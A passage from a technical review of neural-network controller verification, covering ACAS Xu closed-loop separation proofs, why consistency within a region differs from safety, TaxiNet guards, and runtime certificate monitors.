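4. For each of these cells and each possible advisory, calculate which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
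5. Repeat until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, and check whether any remaining cell has them less than 500 feet apart.

Step 2 does not require the network to be consistent within a cell. If a cell contains both "weak left" and "clear of conflict", the calculation follows both. For every cell, the solver supplies a weaker guarantee that if the input lies in that cell, the advisory is one of a listed few. An inconsistent cell does no harm if all its listed advisories lead to safety.

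The table shows the smallest horizontal separation that Irfan and colleagues could prove, for the networks and for the lookup table used to train them. The first column shows how much either aircraft's turn rate may differ from the expected rate.

| Error in turn rate, degrees per second | Networks | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 feet | 781 feet |
| 0.1 | 819 feet | 410 feet |
| 0.2 | 475 feet | 280 feet |

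With an error of 0.1, the proof succeeds for the networks but fails for the table. It would presumably also have failed for a network that copied the table perfectly and so had no errors by the usual measure. The method overestimates which cells the aircraft can reach, so the true separations may be larger than calculated. The failed proofs therefore don't show that the table is more dangerous than the networks, or that a collision is possible at an error of 0.2. With a coarser grid of 6.86 million cells, the method could not prove safety even with exact turns.

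The result holds for only one pair of constant speeds, 186 feet per second for the aircraft and 142 for the intruder, out of 72 pairs in the lookup table. In the first row, the intruder also flies straight. When both aircraft start far apart at the same altitude, the proof tolerates larger errors. At 0.5 degrees per second, it still gives 820 feet for the networks. The paper defines a strong turn as 3 degrees per second, but its table of turn rates for the closed loop lists 3.5 and swaps left and right for strong turns. Somebody should resolve this discrepancy before relying on the proof, because if it is more than a misprint, the proof is about an aircraft that flies differently from the one described.

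Consistency within a region is thus a poor proxy for safety. The inconsistent networks here kept the aircraft apart under the stated conditions, so inconsistency does not imply danger. Nor does consistency imply safety. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be perfectly consistent but would never avoid another aircraft, and the ACAS Xu networks, which have many verified regions, still led to collisions in the closed-loop tests by Bak and Tran. Mistaking consistency for safety is the more serious error because it can put an unsafe aircraft into service, whereas mistaking inconsistency for danger wastes effort and may cause a guard to interrupt a system needlessly.

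TaxiNet's guard is designed to improve accuracy, and Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that better accuracy led to better safety. That was true in this model, but a guard could also raise accuracy by rejecting only harmless errors, such as those that leave the controller's command unchanged. The probability of leaving the taxiway is therefore a better measure of a guard's value than accuracy.

### Guards and closed-loop proofs since 2025

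A quicker but less reliable calculation can easily replace step 2 of the aircraft proof. Peper and colleagues also track which cells their system can reach, but they calculate the controller's actions only at the corners of each cell. Their controller is a network, and its action inside a cell could differ from its actions at all the corners. A solver that listed all the possible actions would find the ones this method misses, at least for a small controller.

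*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* keeps the solver and extends the approach to cameras. For each cell of starting states, the method first simulates many runs to look for a failure. It then computes sound limits on what the learned camera model can generate, which actions the controller can take in response, and which states can follow. Geng and colleagues use measured limits on perception error that vary by region. They have now applied their method to a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, after the hill-climbing car, and again obtained much smaller sets of reachable states than with limits that vary only by time. Neither method relies on a guard to reject images.

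*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) combines a guard with verification more directly, by running the verifier during operation. It concerns systems whose safety argument rests on a certificate, a function of the state whose values show that the system will stay within safe limits as long as certain conditions hold. The certificate is often a neural network, so those conditions must be verified. A monitor computes a set containing every state the system could reach within a short time and checks the conditions only on that set. If the check fails, a fail-safe takes over before the system leaves the certified region.

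The regions therefore form around the system as it moves, so they need not be chosen in advance by clustering or cover the whole state space. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations and added little computation. But it has to observe the system's state, which TaxiNet can only estimate. On a taxiway, such a monitor would need every state compatible with the image, and that set would again depend on measured limits on TaxiNet's errors.
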